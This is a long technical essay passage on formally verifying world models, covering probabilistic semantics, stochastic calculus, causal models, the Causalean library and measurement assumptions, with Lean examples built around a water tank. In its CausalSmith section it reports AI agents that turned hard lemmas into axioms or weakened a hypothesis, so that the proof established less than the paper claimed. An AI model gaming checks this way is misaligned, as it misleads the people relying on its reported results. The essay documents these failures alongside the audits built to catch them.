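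Isabelle had this theory first, in *Quasi Borel Spaces*, a 2022 entry in its archive of proofs that includes the line-fitting program. *Semantic Foundations of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs in Isabelle/HOL* (Hirata, Minamide and Sato, 2023) extends the theory to programs that condition on data and adds a procedure that checks whether a function is allowed. Conditioning weights each possible run by how well it fits the data. These weights need not add up to 1 before rescaling, so such programs need s-finite measures and kernels. Affeldt, Cohen and Saito formalised s-finite kernels for such programs in Rocq in 2023. *Differential Privacy using Quasi-Borel Spaces* (Hirata, 2026) applies the Isabelle theory to differential privacy.

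Lean and Rocq have largely caught up with Isabelle. *Formalizing Quasi-Borel Spaces in Lean 4*, by Vandikas and Sotoudeh, describes a library of more than 8,000 lines that covers more types than the Isabelle version but lacks the line-fitting example. Baudart's *Quasi-Borel Spaces in Rocq*, written with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, includes the example and connects the theory to kernels. According to *Library Before Proof*, the Rocq library contains no unfinished proofs or added axioms.

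Many world models don't need any of this. A distribution over straight lines is a distribution over two real numbers. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule out distributions over continuous curves, and mathlib's ordinary measure theory can handle them.

### Noise in continuous time

Brownian motion is the usual model of continuous random noise, and it is itself a random continuous curve. It starts at 0, and its change over a period of length t is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance t, independently of what came before. To add noise to the continuous tank, one would write

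dh = (1 − h/2) dt + σ dB,

where B is Brownian motion and σ is the strength of the noise.

Defining Brownian motion in Lean takes a few lines, but proving that it exists was a large project, which Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues completed in 2025. They first specified the joint distribution of B at any finite list of times and proved that these distributions agree with one another. Kolmogorov's extension theorem then gives a process defined at all times, but does not guarantee that its paths are continuous. To get continuous paths, they used the Kolmogorov-Chentsov theorem, which guarantees a continuous version if changes over short periods are small enough on average. The average fourth power of a change over a period of length t is 3t², which is small enough. Isabelle already had narrower forms of both theorems. When Degenne and colleagues wrote, they had not yet proved that Brownian motion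 starts afresh at a random stopping time, such as the moment when a tank first reaches 10.

The noisy equation can't be a statement about derivatives, because Brownian paths have no derivative at any time. Its meaning comes from an integral with respect to B, called the Itô integral. Coelho (2026) constructed this integral in Lean in *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* and proved Itô's formula, which replaces the chain rule of ordinary calculus:

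f(B_T) − f(B_0) = ∫ f′(B) dB + ½ ∫ f″(B) ds,

with both integrals running from time 0 to T. The last term is new. Cut one minute into n equal pieces and add up the squares of the changes in B. For a smooth path the sum would tend to 0 as n grows. For Brownian motion its average is 1 and its mean squared error is exactly 2/n, so it settles at 1 and the second derivative keeps contributing.

Coelho's formula requires the first three derivatives of f to be bounded, which excludes f(x) = x², the first example in most textbooks. The wider project in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) relaxes this to allow derivatives that grow exponentially. Squares matter for control because the Lyapunov function of the continuous tank was (h − 2)².

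That still isn't enough for most noisy world models, because the formula applies to functions of time and B, while the water level is a separate process that B drives. For this tank, one can write the level explicitly as an Itô integral with known weights. A tank with a nonlinear outflow would need a theorem that solutions to stochastic differential equations exist and an Itô formula for those solutions. Coelho's results include neither. For now, it is probably better to approximate such a model with discrete steps and prove the error bound separately.

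Discrete time is also enough for some results about learning. The Q-learning algorithm estimates from experience the long-run reward of each action in each state. Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* proves that these estimates converge to the right values with probability 1, both for independent samples and for samples from a single run of a Markov chain. The proof treats the squared size of the error much like a Lyapunov function and uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to define the probability of a run. Convergence in the limit doesn't bound the error after a finite number of samples. Such bounds usually rely on concentration inequalities, which limit how far a random quantity is likely to stray from its average. Bruni, Cohen and colleagues have been building a general probability library in Rocq to formalise these inequalities.

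### When nobody knows the probabilities

The model so far assumes that the drain fails with a probability of exactly 0.01, a number somebody would have to estimate from measurements. Often nobody can justify a single number. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. A common way to represent it is with a set of distributions, and the safety proof then has to hold for every distribution in the set.

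Suppose we know only that each use of the drain fails with probability at most 0.01, whatever has happened before. This allows a drain that works better in summer, and one whose failure probability an adversary picks afresh at every step. The same V still works. If the drain fails with probability p at level x, the expected value of V after the step is

(1 − p) V(x − 1) + p V(x + 1).

This increases with p and equals V(x) when p is 0.01, so the expected value falls for any smaller p. The limit of 0.00102 therefore holds for every tank in the set.

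The words "whatever has happened before" are essential. Suppose the drain jams with probability 0.01 at each use and then stays jammed. After the first failure, the next use is certain to fail, so this tank is outside the set. It has about a 99% probability of overflowing within 1,000 steps.

Lean can express the stronger theorem without any new theory. Marion's version of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem allows Markov kernels that depend on the whole history, so the stronger theorem can begin "for every family of Markov kernels in which the drain fails with probability at most 0.01". Each adversary strategy is one such family.

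Work in Isabelle has gone further in treating sets of probability distributions as objects. Hölzl's library of Markov models includes Markov decision processes, in which each state has a set of distributions and a controller or adversary picks one at each step. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz later used Isabelle to verify algorithms that find the best choices.

All three systems seem to lack a general library of imprecise probability, with rules for combining sets of distributions and updating them on evidence. Surprisingly, evidence can widen the range of possible probabilities. For example, if a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias are tossed and we learn only that they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads changes from ½ to the second coin's probability of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A world model that updates on sensor readings would need theorems about when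 this can happen.

### Computing the probability

The proof of the 0.00102 bound relied on somebody thinking of V. Mathlib's measure on histories can't help to find the number, because its definition is noncomputable, so a user has to add the computation separately. For the tank this is easy:

```lean
-- probabilities of overflowing within n steps, from levels 7, 8, 9 and 10
def risk : Nat → Rat × Rat × Rat × Rat
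  | 0     => (0, 0, 0, 0)
  | n + 1 =>
    let (r7, r8, r9, r10) := risk n
    (r8, 99/100 * r7 + 1/100 * r9,
     99/100 * r8 + 1/100 * r10, 99/100 * r9 + 1/100)

#eval ((risk 1000).2.1 * 1000000).floor
```

Each line of the calculation covers the levels the tank could be at after one more step. Lean prints 503, so the probability from level 8 is between 503 and 504 in a million. `risk` is only a program that computes with fractions. Someone still has to prove, by induction on n, that it returns the probabilities the Markov kernel defines.

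Probabilistic model checkers, such as the widely used PRISM and Storm, do such calculations automatically. A user describes a finite model in a short program and asks for the probability of an overflow within 1,000 steps. The model checker then builds the table of states and computes the probability, so nobody has to find a certificate. These tools also compute the highest and lowest probabilities over all strategies in a Markov decision process, so they can cover many cases of Knightian uncertainty.

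A model checker is the better tool for one finite tank, but the number of states grows quickly as tanks are added. Ten independent tanks with five levels each have nearly ten million joint states, and each further tank multiplies that by five. A proof can cover m tanks by adding up their individual bounds, which gives a combined bound of at most 0.00102m whether or not failures in different tanks are independent. It can also leave the failure probability as a variable or let the level be a real number. Model checkers can do some of this in restricted cases, mostly for small models.

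The other difference is trust, because model checkers are large programs that usually compute in floating-point arithmetic, and some of their methods stop when the numbers have almost stopped changing. On the random tank, a crude version that stopped once no probability changed by more than 0.00001 would finish after four steps and put the probability of an eventual overflow from level 8 at one in a million. The true probability is 1. PRISM and Storm avoid this mistake by first looking for states from which the outcome is certain, but such a stopping rule can still give wrong answers on less obvious models. A safer method, interval iteration, keeps an upper and a lower bound and stops when they are close together. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues have verified a floating-point implementation of it in Isabelle, including the rounding.

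A model checker could also supply the certificate. For a finite model, the conditions on V are a list of linear inequalities, which ordinary optimisation software can solve. Lean would then check the table of fractions with the same kind of arithmetic as above, so nobody would have to trust the program that found it.

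## Causes and interventions

In the tank's records, the level is always high when the drain is open, so a model fitted to those records predicts a high level from an open drain. That prediction is right for someone who sees that the drain is open but wrong for someone about to open it by hand, because forcing the drain open does not raise the level. A world model used to judge actions has to predict the effects of interventions, and conditional probabilities only describe what to expect given an observation.

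The first Lean model of the tank already separates the two, because its `update` function accepts any legal action, including those the valve rule would not produce. A probability distribution over recorded levels and valve positions has no such function, so the distinction matters most for models built from data.

### The tank as a structural causal model

A structural causal model has a list of variables and, for each one, a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from other variables and outside influences. Five variables are enough for one step of the tank:

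| Variable | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Level | Comes from outside the model |
| Reading | The level plus any sensor error |
| Valve | Open if the reading is at least 8, otherwise shut |
| Jam | Comes from outside the model |
| Next level | One lower if the valve is open and the drain has not jammed, otherwise one higher |

An arrow runs from each variable to every variable whose mechanism uses it. This gives the chain level → reading → valve → next level, plus arrows from level and jam to next level. The graph is acyclic, so the outside influences determine exactly one outcome.

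The intervention do(valve = open) replaces the valve's mechanism with the constant "open" and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Suppose the sensor is exact, the drain works and the level is 7. Normally the valve stays shut and the water rises to 8. Under the intervention, the water still starts at 7 but falls to 6. The records contain no such step, because every recorded step with an open valve starts at 8.

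On the graph, the same intervention deletes the arrow from reading to valve, which is called graph surgery. Anna Zhang conjectured in a 2025 thesis at MIT that deleting arrows and replacing mechanisms are equivalent. They can't be literally the same, as Makhija (2026) points out in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, because surgery does not distinguish forcing the valve open from forcing it shut. Makhija instead compares the dependencies that remain, and proves in Lean that they agree. The core of the argument is short enough to write out here:

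```lean
abbrev Mechanisms (V U : Type) (X : V → Type) :=
  (v : V) → U → ((w : V) → X w) → X v

variable {V U : Type} {X : V → Type}

def intervene (F : Mechanisms V U X) (i : (v : V) → Option (X v)) :
    Mechanisms V U X :=
  fun v u x => (i v).getD (F v u x)

def DependsOn (F : Mechanisms V U X) (v w : V) : Prop :=
  ∃ (u : U) (x y : (z : V) → X z),
    (∀ z, z ≠ w → x z = y z) ∧ F v u x ≠ F v u y

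theorem surgery (F : Mechanisms V U X) (i : (v : V) → Option (X v))
    (v w : V) :
    DependsOn (intervene F i) v w ↔ i v = none ∧ DependsOn F v w := by
  unfold DependsOn intervene
  cases i v <;> simp
```

Here `V` is the type of variables, `X` assigns each variable a type of values, and `i` is the intervention, which gives a value for each variable it sets and `none` for the rest. A variable `v` depends on `w` if changing `w` alone can change the value of `v`. By the theorem, `v` depends on `w` after an intervention exactly when the intervention does not set `v` and `v` depended on `w` before.

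This part doesn't require an acyclic graph or a finite number of variables, although Makhija's results about outcomes require both. None of the results involves probability. One result about outcomes solves the drain puzzle. It shows that an intervention can change a variable only if it forces that variable or one of its ancestors, the variables from which a path of arrows leads to it. The valve isn't an ancestor of the level in the same step, so forcing it open doesn't change that level. Forcing an ancestor doesn't always have an effect, though. If the valve also opened an inlet that replaced exactly what the drain removed, forcing it open wouldn't change the next level.

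An engineer's drawing may also contain arrows that no mechanism uses. The engineer might draw an arrow from jam to reading, in case a jammed drain shakes the sensor, but then write an equation for the reading that ignores jams. This is a cautious mistake, since the arrow allows for an influence that doesn't exist. But Makhija proves that surgery on the drawing matches the mechanisms for every intervention only if the drawing has no unused arrows.

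In these models, unlike in the first tank, the values that an intervention may impose can't depend on the state, so somebody can drain an empty tank to −1, as in the Isabelle version.

### Reading independence off the graph

With more variables, it is hard to see which ones carry information about which. d-separation tests for this using only the graph. It considers every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable in the middle of a path is a mediator if the arrows pass through it, a confounder if both arrows point away from it, and a collider if both point into it. A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains a mediator or confounder on that path. A path is also blocked if it has a collider that is unknown and whose descendants are all unknown. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked.

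In the tank, the reading mediates between the level and the valve, so once we know the reading, knowing the level as well doesn't help us predict the valve's position. The current level is a confounder of the reading and the next level because it affects both, so if we know only the valve's position, the reading still helps to predict the next level.

The level and the jam are independent, but both affect the next level, which makes it a collider. Suppose the sensor is exact and we learn that the next level is 9. Then the level was 8 if the drain jammed and 10 if it worked, so we can now work out either the level or the jam from the other.

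Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, explain the collider rule, which puzzles many people, without using probability. They ask whether changing one variable can force another to change while the known variables keep their values. Suppose a tank is at level 10 with a working drain, and the next level is known to be 9. If the drain jams, the next level becomes 11. To restore it to 9, we may adjust only variables that feed into it without passing through another known variable. Lowering the current level to 8 works, so jamming the drain can force a change in the current level. Two variables are semantically separated if no sequence of such changes and adjustments, starting from the first variable, alters the second under any mechanisms that fit the graph.

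Zhang and colleagues prove in Rocq that semantic separation and d-separation coincide for any two distinct variables outside the known set in a finite acyclic graph. All variables take values in the same set, which must have at least two members and a procedure for deciding whether two members are equal. Whole numbers have such a procedure, but real numbers don't without classical axioms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that exact equality is in any case a doubtful test for real measurements.

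To connect the graph to probabilities, one has to prove that d-separated variables are independent given the known variables. Sargsyan (2026) does this for finite distributions in Cubical Agda, a version of the proof assistant Agda in which a proof that two things are equal is also a program that converts one into the other. The general theorem covers every finite acyclic graph, but only when the known variables are set by intervention. When they are merely observed, the proofs cover only a single mediator, confounder or collider pattern.

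The tank shows why this restriction matters. A technician setting the display to 8 doesn't change the probabilities of the different levels, but a sensor reading of 8 makes a level near 8 much more likely. A controller that learns from its sensor therefore needs the theorem about observation. Sargsyan also leaves out continuous distributions and the converse theorem, that whenever d-separation fails, the variables are dependent in some distribution that fits the graph.

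An earlier version of this development postulated a false identity about probabilities, from which one could derive a contradiction. Sargsyan removed the postulate but kept the file that derived the contradiction. Agda now rejects that file.

### From records to effects

An effect is identified if the records and the causal assumptions together determine it. Suppose engineers run many tests, half starting at 7 and half at 8. The drain never jams, but sensor errors put the valve in the wrong position in a tenth of the runs at each starting level. Of the runs with an open valve, 10% start at 7 and fall to 6, and 90% start at 8 and fall to 7, so the average next level is 6.9. With a shut valve, it is 8.1. The difference between these averages is 1.2 units, but the drain's true effect is to lower the water by 2.

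The level is a confounder here, and back-door adjustment corrects for it by weighting each level by its share of all runs:

P(next | do(valve = open)) = Σₗ P(next | valve = open, level = l) · P(level = l).

The averages become 6.5 with the valve open and 8.5 with it shut, a difference of 2. The formula works because the level blocks the path valve ← reading ← level → next level.

The reading blocks that path too, but adjusting for it would fail. The valve never opens at a reading below 8, so the records contain no data on what an open valve does there, and the calculation divides 0 by 0. Lean defines that quotient as 0, which would hide the missing data. A correct theorem must assume that the combinations of reading and valve position used in the adjustment occur.

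The Lean library Causalean contains this theorem. Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Causal Smith*, describe the library as holding 8,179 definitions and theorems in about 302,000 lines, including results on experiments and statistical estimators. It includes a proof of front-door adjustment, which can use a mediator to identify a causal effect when the confounder is unrecorded. It also covers Rule 2 of the do-calculus, which gives conditions under which observing a value and imposing it lead to the same prediction. Sargsyan proves forms of all three do-calculus rules, but on models with two or three variables. Causalean also has a proof that the formulas produced by the ID algorithm, a general method for finding such adjustments, are correct for discrete variables under a positivity condition.

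People chose the library's contents and main definitions, AI agents drafted statements and proofs, and a person reviewed the statements. The library has no handwritten axioms, but some proofs about finite graphs rely on Lean running compiled code and accepting the result.

### What CausalSmith does with the library

CausalSmith is a system of AI agents that uses Causalean to produce new results. The agents choose a topic or take one from a researcher, propose a theorem, and work out a solution in ordinary mathematical English. They store it as a graph of definitions, assumptions and lemmas, and give each one a Lean counterpart with `sorry` in place of any missing proof. Other agents then fill in the proofs and write a paper. Lemmas that later projects might reuse go into Causalean.

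An agent can get Lean to accept a file without proving the intended result by leaving a `sorry`, declaring an axiom, or writing a statement that is true for a trivial reason. Lean reports the first two on request, but it can't detect the third. For example, an agent could define "the valve and the next level have no hidden common cause" as `True` and then prove it without ruling out a hidden common cause.

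These failures have occurred in practice. In one run an agent turned the hard lemmas into axioms, and in another it altered a hypothesis and proved something weaker than the paper claimed. CausalSmith therefore has agents compare every Lean statement with the English claim, and two models recheck the finished work. Tan and Syrgkanis have not measured how often this audit is wrong.

Of 144 recorded runs, the system accepted 14 and rated 59 as sound but not novel enough. The other 71 failed. The 94 runs on identification and structural models produced only one accepted result. All 14 successes filled a gap in an existing setting. The best constructs an estimator of a treatment's average effect whose error matches a published lower bound, which the Lean theorem explicitly assumes as a hypothesis. None of the 51 runs that tried to weaken an assumption succeeded, often because the result was correct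 but routine. World models most need weaker assumptions, so for now the library looks more useful for them than the discoveries do.

### A climate emulator

People outside the project have started to build on Causalean. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi et al., 2026) studies climate emulators, neural networks that learn to predict how the climate evolves. In historical data, carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature rise together, so an emulator can attribute too much of the atmosphere's warming to carbon dioxide. It then makes poor predictions about, for example, how the atmosphere would have behaved if carbon dioxide had stayed at its 1940 level while the oceans warmed as they did.

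Their remedy is to show the network a constant carbon dioxide level s₀ and add the direct effect of the real level s from known physics:

prediction = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s).

G is the network, x the current climate state, z the other inputs, and Γ the known direct effect. The network is then retrained on the same historical data.

About 900 lines of Lean, built on mathlib and Causalean, prove the core identification result. If two causal models satisfy the assumptions and produce the same records, they agree about what happens when somebody sets s to a given value. There are four main assumptions:

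- Γ correctly describes the direct effect of s on every variable it directly influences.
- That effect adds the same amount whatever the other variables are.
- The causes of s are independent of all other disturbances in the system.
- The responses in the records determine the response at the requested value.

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. The factories that emit carbon dioxide also emit particles that affect the climate, and the tank's valve would violate the assumption because the valve responds to the level. The last assumption holds if the requested pathway value has positive probability in the data. Continuity is enough inside the observed range, but no record can verify the assumption beyond it.

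The theorem shows that the records contain the answer, but not that the retrained network finds it. The evidence for that is experimental. The network's overall climate error fell by 18–32% on simulations with large carbon dioxide shifts that were absent from its training data.

### Loops, continuous time and counterfactuals

Feedback is central to control, but most of these theorems assume acyclic graphs. Suppose the valve responded to the level at the end of the same step, after both the inflow and the drain. Starting from 7, an open valve would leave 6, which requires it to be shut, and a shut valve would leave 8, which requires it to be open, so the equations have no solution. If the valve instead opened below 8, both positions would satisfy the equations. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, 2025) explains that the possible lack of a unique solution is a basic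 obstacle for cyclic models, and that their theory is much less developed than the acyclic one. The paper extends the cyclic theory, with proofs on paper. Makhija's theorem about dependencies applies to loops, but it doesn't establish whether any outcome exists.

If we model the tank in discrete time steps, we can remove the feedback loop by giving each step its own variables for the level, reading and valve, so that arrows only point forwards in time. That doesn't work in continuous time, and the main theorems listed for Causalean include none about continuous time. We can still replace the valve's law in a differential equation with a constant and prove theorems about the new equation. This approach is probably more practical for control problems at present than a general causal library.

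A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. For example, a drain might have a low and a high setting, each of which jams 1% of the time. In one model, the same debris jams both settings. In another, each setting is jammed by a different, unrelated kind of debris. Both models give the same probabilities for every experiment, because each use of the drain has only one setting. But if the drain jammed today on high, the first model implies that it would certainly have jammed on low, while the second gives a probability of 1%.

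Causalean has many theorems about average effects, which don't require choosing between such models. Makhija can compare two interventions under the same outside influences but has no probabilities for inferring those influences from what happened. Sargsyan excludes counterfactuals. Despite its title, the climate paper's theorem is about the distribution that follows an intervention, not individual cases.

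### Whether the graph is right

If the causal graph is level → reading → valve, Lean can prove that forcing the valve open does not change the level. With the arrows reversed (valve → reading → level), a user can write mechanisms under which forcing the valve open raises the level, and Lean will accept a proof of that too. Each proof shows that its conclusion follows from the model, but neither is evidence that the model's graph is correct.

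Records may not reveal the causal direction either. Causalean includes the theorem that two acyclic graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders with unconnected parents. The two chains connect the same pairs and have no colliders, so they imply the same independences. One can infer the direction under further assumptions, for instance that all effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, but those assumptions need justification.

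Zhang and colleagues use their theorem to show when an experiment refutes a graph. The tank's graph d-separates the jam from the reading when no other variable is conditioned on, so an engineer can test it by jamming the drain on purpose and watching the sensor during that step. If the reading changes, and the engineer did not also knock the sensor while jamming the drain, the graph is wrong. If the reading stays the same, the graph may still lack an arrow, because the jam might affect the reading only at other tank levels.

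## Measurements, and the assumptions no proof can check

Experiments can also supply the numbers in a model. The random tank's overflow bound assumes that the drain fails with probability at most 0.01 per use, and someone has to test valves to justify that figure. A proof assistant can represent the test results as an axiom, a hypothesis of a theorem, a parameter with its own bounds, or a table of raw data.

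### Hypotheses and axioms

Suppose two laboratories measure the failure rate of the same type of valve, and an engineer records both results as axioms:

```lean
axiom rate  : ℚ
axiom lab_A : rate = 8 / 1000
axiom lab_B : rate = 12 / 1000

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := by
  have h := lab_A.symm.trans lab_B
  norm_num at h
```

The two axioms together imply that 0.008 equals 0.012, so Lean now accepts a proof of any proposition. Repeated measurements nearly always differ a little, so anyone who records enough of them as exact axioms will introduce the same kind of contradiction.

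As a hypothesis, the same information does much less damage. If `overflow p n` is the probability that the tank overflows within *n* steps when the drain fails with probability *p*, the statement of the theorem is:

```lean
theorem tank_bound (p : ℚ) (h0 : 0 ≤ p) (hp : p ≤ 1 / 100) :
    overflow p 1000 ≤ 102 / 100000
```

This theorem covers every valve with a low enough failure rate but doesn't establish which valves those are. Someone who trusts the first laboratory can apply it with *p* = 0.008, but someone who trusts the second cannot, because 0.012 is too high. If an author assumes both results in one theorem, that theorem becomes vacuous but the rest of the library is unaffected. The assumption also appears in the theorem's statement, whereas an axiom may be many files away, and a reader has to run `#print axioms` to find it.

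An author with many theorems about valves can put `p`, `h0` and `hp` into a structure, just as the particle structure includes a proof that the particle's mass is positive. This saves repetition, but readers then have to read the structure's definition to find the assumptions.

*Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) applies the same rule where nearly all the physics is assumed. The Seiberg–Witten solution describes the low-energy behaviour of a quantum field theory. Physicists trust the solution, but nobody can derive it rigorously because the theory itself has not been rigorously constructed. Douglas writes the physical premises as eight named hypotheses, which appear in the statements of the theorems that use them. He reserves Lean's `axiom` keyword for mathematics. The main case needs five axioms, all classical theorems that he cites from textbooks instead of proving.

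Hypotheses can still be wrong without anyone noticing. An early version of one of Douglas's hypotheses described a quantity as a sum with free coefficients. Every candidate theory satisfied it, because one coefficient could always be chosen to make up the difference. The equivalent for the tank would be "there is a correction that turns the sensor reading into the true level", which is always true because the correction can be the difference between the two. Douglas suggests asking, for every "there exists" in a hypothesis, what stops somebody from working backwards from the answer. Another hypothesis was too strong. It required a symmetry of order exactly 4, but the physical theory has one of order 2, so the theorem would not have applied to the theory it was about.

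Douglas also ran 278 numerical checks in separate software, most of them on the mathematics behind the axioms and definitions. These checks were useful but not sufficient. One set of proposed axioms passed 62 checks at 40-digit precision, but an AI model then reviewed the axioms and found three gaps in what they stated.

### Tables of data

A Lean file can also include the raw results, such as a log of 300 valve trials stored as a list. The kernel can check that the list contains no failures, but not that somebody copied the log correctly or that the log describes what happened.

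*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system for the copying problem. When a language model looks something up with a tool, the system records the result as an axiom. It marks a claim as verified only if Lean can derive it from these axioms, and otherwise abstains. In a test of 120 numerical questions about tables, the system answered all of them correctly, compared with 95% for a baseline with the same tools.

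Axioms are less dangerous when they record only what a source reported. "Laboratory A reported 0.008" and "laboratory B reported 0.012" can both be true. To move from a report to a claim about the valve, an author has to declare a further step, which Ren calls a source lift. An auditor has to judge whether the source deserves to be trusted this way.

### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose engineers use a valve 300 times and it never fails. If its failure rate were exactly 0.01 and the trials were independent, the probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. Lean can check that any higher rate makes a clean run less likely still:

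```lean
set_option exponentiation.threshold 300 in
theorem clean_run (p : ℝ) (h : 1 / 100 < p) (h1 : p ≤ 1) :
    (1 - p) ^ 300 < 1 / 20 := by
  calc (1 - p) ^ 300 ≤ (99 / 100) ^ 300 :=
        pow_le_pow_left₀ (by linarith) (by linarith) 300
    _ < 1 / 20 := by norm_num
```

The first line lets Lean evaluate powers with exponents as large as 300. The theorem shows that a valve with a failure rate above 0.01 would pass the test less than 5% of the time. This is what engineers mean when they say the trials support a failure rate of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence.

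A valve with a failure rate above 0.01 can pass the test by luck, so a pass doesn't prove that the rate is at most 0.01. Even giving that claim a probability of 95% requires a prior, a distribution over rates from before the test. Someone who began by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely can put the probability at 95.1%, and someone who began with a low opinion of the manufacturer will get a lower figure. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) makes the general point that theories predict data but no amount of data implies a theory, so a formal proof that runs from data to theory has to assume something extra, such as a probability model.

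Putting the test and the tank into a single theorem avoids having to assume a limit on the rate. Whatever the rate is, the probability that a valve passes all 300 trials and the tank then overflows within 1,000 steps is below 0.00003. The worst case is a rate close to 0.01, because valves with much lower rates seldom cause an overflow and those with much higher rates seldom pass. The bound applies to the whole procedure, so a particular valve that has passed may still be a bad one.

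All of this assumes that the trials were independent and that the valve in the tank behaves like the one on the test bench. Lean can check neither assumption. A valve that works 300 times in clean water may fail more often with grit in the pipe.

### The valve that stays stuck

The drain that jams with probability 0.01 at each use and then stays jammed shows why independence matters. In 1,000 steps the tank uses the drain about 500 times, so the probability of a jam is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.993. The tank overflows within three steps of a jam, which is why the chance of an overflow is 99%. The proof of the 0.00102 limit is still valid, but the limit does not apply to this drain, because it holds only if failures stay rare whatever has happened before.

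The 300 trials can't distinguish a valve that sticks from one whose failures are independent, because both get through 300 uses without failing with probability 0.99³⁰⁰. They differ only in what happens after a failure, and the log contains no failures.

Engineers could drop the independence assumption and rely instead on the drain almost never jamming. Keeping the old limit of 0.00102 would then require a jam rate of about two in a million, and supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes nearly 1.5 million trials without a jam. In Lean, the independence assumption that replaces those trials is a few words in one hypothesis. Running some valves until they fail, and then continuing to use them, would take far less testing.

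### Estimating a model from records

The ½ in the continuous tank's equation also has to come from measurement. Engineers estimate such models from recorded inputs and outputs, a process called system identification. When Mejari and colleagues published their introduction to Lean in November 2026, they knew of no earlier work on system identification in a proof assistant.

The main result they formalise is a lemma from Lennart Ljung's textbook about recovering noise. Suppose that the error in a sensor reading at time *t* is

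v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t − 1),

where e(t) is a fresh random disturbance at each step. To predict the next error, an engineer needs the last disturbance, but can observe only v. Substituting the equation into itself again and again suggests a formula:

e(t) = v(t) + ½v(t − 1) + ¼v(t − 2) + …

Ljung's lemma shows that this kind of inversion works if the filter that turns e into v and its inverse are both stable. The textbook also assumes that the disturbances are independent, with mean zero and finite variance.

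The textbook proof regroups the terms of an infinite double sum. Changing the order of terms can change the value of an infinite sum, and Lean would not accept the step without a justification. Mejari and colleagues then found a case where the step fails. If e(t) = 2⁻ᵗ, each disturbance is half the one before, v(t) = 0 at every time, and the formula gives 0 instead of e(t). These disturbances double without limit at each step back in time, so they wouldn't count as noise, but the lemma as stated didn't exclude them.

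Either of two assumptions about the disturbances repairs the lemma. If they are bounded, the formula holds for every possible sequence, and if they only have finite variance, it holds with probability 1. The Lean theorem for the second case assumes only that the filters are stable and the average size of the disturbances is bounded. The disturbances don't have to be independent or have mean zero.

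The version a world model needs depends on how the model treats noise. In a probabilistic model, the exceptional sequences have total probability 0, so they can't affect a bound on the chance of an overflow. A nondeterministic model needs the bounded version because it has no probabilities, and a safety proof for it has to cover every sequence.

Mejari and colleagues also prove that ARX models, a common type, are identifiable. An ARX model predicts the next output as a weighted sum of past inputs and outputs, and it is identifiable if two different sets of weights can't give the same predictions on all signals. The proof uses a single pulse as input, which isolates one weight at a time. A particular set of records may not vary enough to separate the weights. A safety proof would need a limit on the error of an estimate after a given number of readings, and neither result provides one.

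### Changing one's mind

When Lean accepts a theorem, no later evidence can overturn it, and other theorems can build on it indefinitely. But one week of bad test results can reverse a belief about a valve. If a library used an axiom to prove the theorem "this valve's failure rate is at most 0.01", somebody would have to withdraw the theorem after such a week, along with everything that used it.

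Bayesian updating can avoid this by making the data an argument of a function. The library contains a function that takes a prior and some data and returns the updated distribution, along with proofs about it. When new data arrive, the function returns a new value and the theorems do not change. Mathlib already has the posterior distributions this requires.

Medvedev and colleagues tried this with two AI agents, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For each question, the agent proposed a model and its assumptions, Lean checked the proof, and a person approved or rejected the assumptions. One question concerned a box of 50 black and white balls. In such boxes, the fraction of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first ten balls drawn, without replacement, are all black. Both agents proved that the next ball is black with probability 313/384, or about 82%.

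The mean and standard deviation don't determine this answer, so both agents had to assume a shape for the prior, and both chose the beta-binomial, a standard choice. Suppose instead that out of every 168 boxes, 70 contain 35 black balls, 75 contain 36, and 23 contain only black balls. The mean and standard deviation are the same, but ten black balls in a row now make an all-black box very likely, and Lean would also accept a proof that the next ball is black with a probability of about 96%.

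On other questions the agents' assumptions did differ. Asked how long coffee takes to cool from 90°C to 60°C, one agent ignored the heat stored in the mug and calculated about 22 minutes. The other included that heat, chose its own cup, and proved a range of 30 to 32 minutes. When it let its parameters vary over ranges it considered plausible, the proved range widened to 18 to 59 minutes, which is probably the most useful of these answers.

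The agents also estimated the number of fish in a simulated lake. One proved that its average estimate was between 5,870 and 5,880 under its assumption about how easy fish were to detect. The estimate fell to between 2,830 and 2,840 if they were easier to detect, and rose to between 17,000 and 17,100 if they were harder to detect. The other agent's estimate was about 3,400. Each agent requested its own observations, so their data may have differed as well as their assumptions. Medvedev and colleagues count both answers as correct, which can only mean that each follows from its own premises.

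The human reviewer had to read only 16 to 97 lines for each answer, out of proofs of 115 to 428 lines, but those lines contain everything that could make the answer wrong about the coffee or the lake.

Updating also can't make up for a possibility that the prior leaves out. Suppose an engineer gives a 10% probability to a valve that sticks and 90% to one whose failures are independent, both with a rate of 0.01. After 300 clean trials the probabilities are still 10% and 90%, because a clean run is equally likely with either valve. The probability of an overflow within 1,000 steps is then about 10%. A failure followed by a success rules out the sticking valve. Two failures in a row raise its probability to about 92%. But if the engineer never thought of a sticking valve and gave it probability 0, that probability stays at 0 even after a hundred failures in a row.

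Including more possibilities is the obvious remedy, but exact updating over a wide range of theories usually requires too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest approximations that use neural networks or random sampling. A proof about the exact posterior would apply to an approximation only with a bound on the error.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

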